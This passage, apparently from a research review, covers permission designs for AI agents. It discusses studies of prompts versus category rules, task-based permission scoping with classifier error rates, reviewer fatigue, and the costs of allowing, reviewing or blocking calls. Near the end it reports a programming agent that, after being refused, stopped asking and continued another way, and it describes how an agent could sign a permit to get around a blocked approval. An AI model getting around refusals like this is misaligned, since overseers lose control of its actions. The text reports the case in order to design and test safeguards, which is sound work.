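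A system that blocks everything gets a perfect score on three of these outcomes because it stops all harm, shows no prompts and takes no time. A system that allows everything also gets a perfect score on three. Prompts and time need to be measured separately because a person can click through ten prompts in less time than it takes to read one. Ghosh's test of the wallet guard reported the first two outcomes, but it didn't require anyone to answer a prompt.

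### Three permission designs, one scripted day

Yan measured all four outcomes in an experiment in August 2026. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach:

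- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Each participant used one of three designs. Under per-action review, they allowed or denied all 18 actions. Under model review, a language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. Under category rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically. Yan assigned the categories by hand, so labelling errors by the program described earlier could not affect the result.

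| | Per-action review | Model review | Category rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions under per-action review and 96.9% under model review, and the share stayed high with category rules.

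After adjustment for the actions and their order, the category rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action review (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the 13 seconds saved could easily be due to chance. The time saved might grow over a longer period, since people write the rules once.

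### Why the category rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They therefore faced prompts later for most of the decisions that the rules could have settled.

The 35 people with category rules faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the remaining 199 triggered prompts. Users approved 133 of those and denied 66, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

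These users also approved a larger share of the overreach they saw (66.8%) than people under per-action review (40.3%) or model review (46.1%). Some of that gap comes from selection, because the people most worried about a category could choose "never" and avoid the prompt. Selection can't explain all of it, because the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with category rules (54%), counting those who had chosen "never" or "allow", compared with 12 of the 34 under per-action review (35%). Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that the rules had dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

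Participants most clearly missed a chance to block overreach in the private information category. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Participants didn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category and kept their other decisions the same, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%, about the same as under model review.

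Participants' stated preferences predicted their later decisions poorly. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to a question about a similar action before the simulated day began later received a prompt for the action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. People also reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, so a company testing its permissions with a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

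### Limits of the experiment

An action can overreach without causing harm. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance he forgot to request. The 39.6% is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks the rules would stop. Even with the airport call excluded, users approved 61% of overreach prompts with category rules, compared with 32% under per-action review.

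Participants also risked none of their own money or data, and they earned $10 for about 11 minutes of work. With a real bank account, they might be more careful on the first day and less careful after several hundred prompts.

Recruitment also raises doubt about the result, because Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random but then recruited more people for category rules only, as that group was small. The late recruits did not create the effect, however, since the differences were larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) in the original random sample, which had just 16 people with category rules.

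The experiment does not show whether finer categories would work better. Three of the four categories included both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. People may have chosen "ask" because no broad rule fitted, or because they like to decide case by case. Yan did not include a group with narrower rules, which could have separated the two explanations.

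A narrower rule would have helped only if it specified the payee or the purpose. No spending cap could have allowed the $35 ride that the user requested while stopping the insurance and the lounge pass, because each cost less than the ride.

### Permissions set for each task

Software could instead work out which permissions a task needs and withhold the rest before the agent starts. Noyan tests this over two papers, using TechCorp, the simulated company mentioned earlier. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* supplied the tasks and labels in July 2026. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) followed in September with the system itself and measurements of its errors.

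Of TechCorp's 15 permissions, four are high-risk (including `database_read`), eight are medium-risk and three are low-risk. Each high-risk permission adds 3 points to an agent's exposure, each medium-risk one adds 2 and each low-risk one adds 1, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of 31 points.

The data are 600 requests that a language model wrote for employees in six departments. The model saw the company's policy but not the list of permissions, so that it would not write requests to fit the list. A model then labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed. In 46 cases in the first version, a plausible request needed a permission that the department could not hold. Most of these exposed gaps in the company's policy, and revising the policy and the permissions reduced the 46 cases to three. A real company could use invented requests in the same way to find where its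 rules would obstruct ordinary work.

One person labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers, and his labels agreed closely with the model's (kappa 0.917). He then reviewed the disagreements alongside the model's reasons and decided that he had been wrong in half of them, which raised kappa to 0.967. The September paper cites only the higher figure, although the lower one is a better measure of independent agreement.

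Noyan's system grants a permission only if the department is allowed to hold it, a classifier predicts from the request that the task needs it, and it doesn't form a prohibited combination with another permission. High-risk permissions require a more confident prediction than low-risk ones. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests. The other 100 requests were used to test that model, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a simple method based on word counts.

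| Classifier | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |

Neither language model is simply better. RoBERTa-large grants less that an attacker could use, while Haiku interrupts less work.

In the main result, department limits alone removed 27.9% of the 31 points of exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, on a slightly stricter setting than the one in the table. This measure counts removing needed permissions as a gain, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. That flaw matters less here because only about 0.5 of the roughly 4.9 points left per task came from permissions the task did not need.

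The drawback is that 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Noyan's standard for real use, set before the test, was fewer than 10% of tasks with a missing permission and an average precision (the share of grants that are correct) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. In practice, many of the incomplete tasks would prompt the user for the missing permission, and Yan's participants approved many of the permissions they were prompted for.

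### Where the permissions were too coarse

The permission `database_read` accounted for 34% of the remaining unneeded exposure. It covers both a table of public prices and a table of customers' personal details, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. Noyan recommends splitting the permission by data sensitivity and argues that this would now help more than a better classifier.

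That is probably right, but in the July data the reviewer and the model agreed on a task's sensitivity only 60% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about the middle level. A finer permission would help only if the company could label its data more reliably, perhaps by marking whole tables in advance instead of judging each request.

The prohibited combinations also worked poorly with broad permissions. One rule removes internet access from an agent that can read a database, with an exception for the data department. The three rules of this kind changed nothing when the classifier was working. With the classifier switched off, they reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the prohibited pair. Muruaga's design checks the pair when the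 agent tries to use the second permission, which should avoid most of these needless blocks.

### How far synthetic tasks support the claim

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is probably too large to come from sampling error alone, so it is reasonable evidence that permissions for one task can be much narrower than permissions for a job. The error rates are less certain because, with 100 test requests, a measured rate of 21% is consistent with a true rate from about 14% to 30%.

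Every request was legitimate, so the test measures unnecessary access but not resistance to attack. An attacker who could alter the request might get the classifier to grant more access. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned those departments' habits.

No agent carried out the tasks either. Noyan counted a task as completed if the system granted all the permissions on its label. Real tasks often change direction. For example, an agent investigating an alert may read a ticket and find that it needs the source code. The classifier receives only the first request, so it would have to deny the new permission or grant too many permissions at the start.

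### What people report about permission decisions

Software practitioners know more about agents than Yan's participants, but they describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower than 48%.

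What they would grant depended on much more than the type of action:

| Request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to grant access with clear bounds | 81% |
| Less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56% |
| Would never grant deletion | 23% |

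The last three rows suggest that some classes of action should always be blocked, at least for this group. Most people would allow deletion in some circumstances, so it isn't one of those classes. Several interviewees judged a deletion by whether they could restore the file.

Ordinary users also make different decisions within one broad category. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed about 200 people imaginary requests to share their data. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" 44% of the time when the tool was a calendar and 18% when it was cloud storage, where the agent would fetch documents such as passport scans. A single rule for travel data would suit one of these tools badly.

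Participants overshared much more often than they withheld necessary data. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. A prompt that explains why the agent is requesting data could therefore help, but only if the explanation is true.

Wu and colleagues then trained a system to predict these decisions, so that it could answer some prompts for the user. It was right 85.1% of the time, and it wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. For the quarter of requests where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%. By comparison, a program that always answered "share" would be right 69% of the time, because that is how often users agreed to share. The researchers also excluded every answer that meant "ask me next time", and these are presumably the harder cases. Because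 the system is trained to match users' decisions, even a perfect version would repeat their oversharing.

Another reason to be cautious about learning from past answers, according to Salerno and colleagues, is that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would read nothing and just test the result.

Users can also misjudge what a setting does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely inspect or control. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent once created an email draft without asking. A draft does little harm, but the example shows why a test has to record the agent's actions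 as well as its settings. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

### Choosing a rule, a prompt or a block

The earlier worked example compared the cost of allowing, reviewing and blocking a call. The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the reviewers. Let `L` be the expected loss from a call if it runs without review, and `m` the share of bad calls that reviewers let through. With a 5-dollar review and a 50-dollar cost for blocking, a review costs `5 + mL`. Human review is then the cheapest choice when:

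`5 / (1 − m) < L < 45 / m`

Below that range the company should allow the call, and above it the company should block.

| Bad calls that reviewers let through | Allow if the expected loss is below | Block if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | Never |
| 10% | $5.56 | $450 |
| 40% | $8.33 | $112.50 |
| Two thirds | $15 | $67.50 |

The 40% and two-thirds rows roughly match how much overreach Yan's participants approved under per-action review and category rules. A company treasurer would presumably examine a 100,000-dollar allowance more carefully than those participants examined a lounge pass, so the company should measure its own reviewers by mixing test calls into their normal work. Reviewers also refuse some good calls, and refusing 6% of them, as people did under per-action review, would add about 3 dollars to the cost of each review.

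A1, with an expected loss of 50 cents, should run in every row. A2, at 100 dollars, should be reviewed if reviewers miss 40% of bad calls but blocked if they miss two thirds. A3, at 30,000 dollars, should be blocked unless reviewers miss fewer than about one bad call in 670. Refusing A2 and stating the limit, as the wallet policy does, is sensible even with good reviewers.

T3, the payment of 90,000 to a new address, needs separate treatment because blocking a genuine payment of that size could cost much more than 50 dollars. If 1 in 50 such payments is bad, the expected loss is 1,800 dollars per payment, and reviewers who miss 40% of bad payments reduce it only to 720 dollars. The company would do better to improve the review, for example by having someone phone the payee on a number already in its records.

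Apart from the cost, the choice between a rule and a prompt depends on who has the information. A rule works when software can check the fact that separates good calls from bad ones, such as whether a supplier is on the list. A prompt makes sense when only a person knows that fact, such as whether the accountant ordered a payment. The prompt should ask about it directly ("Did you order this payment?") and show the recipient, the amount and whether anyone can undo the action. Changes of control are so rare and so costly that the agent should not be able to request them.

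An "ask" rule should be a deliberate choice, because it leaves the decision open. Yan suggests that the interface show which actions would later prompt the user, and that it offer a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Because practitioners report fatigue, users should confirm such a rule when they aren't in the middle of a task. For a wallet, the rule should also have an amount limit and an expiry date. For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which users can cancel.

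A block has to cover the effect as well as the particular call. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a programming agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new method complied with his refusals. In the wallet, an agent that cannot call `approve` for an unknown spender might sign a permit instead, so the company should test each block by giving the agent a task that it can finish only by bypassing the block.
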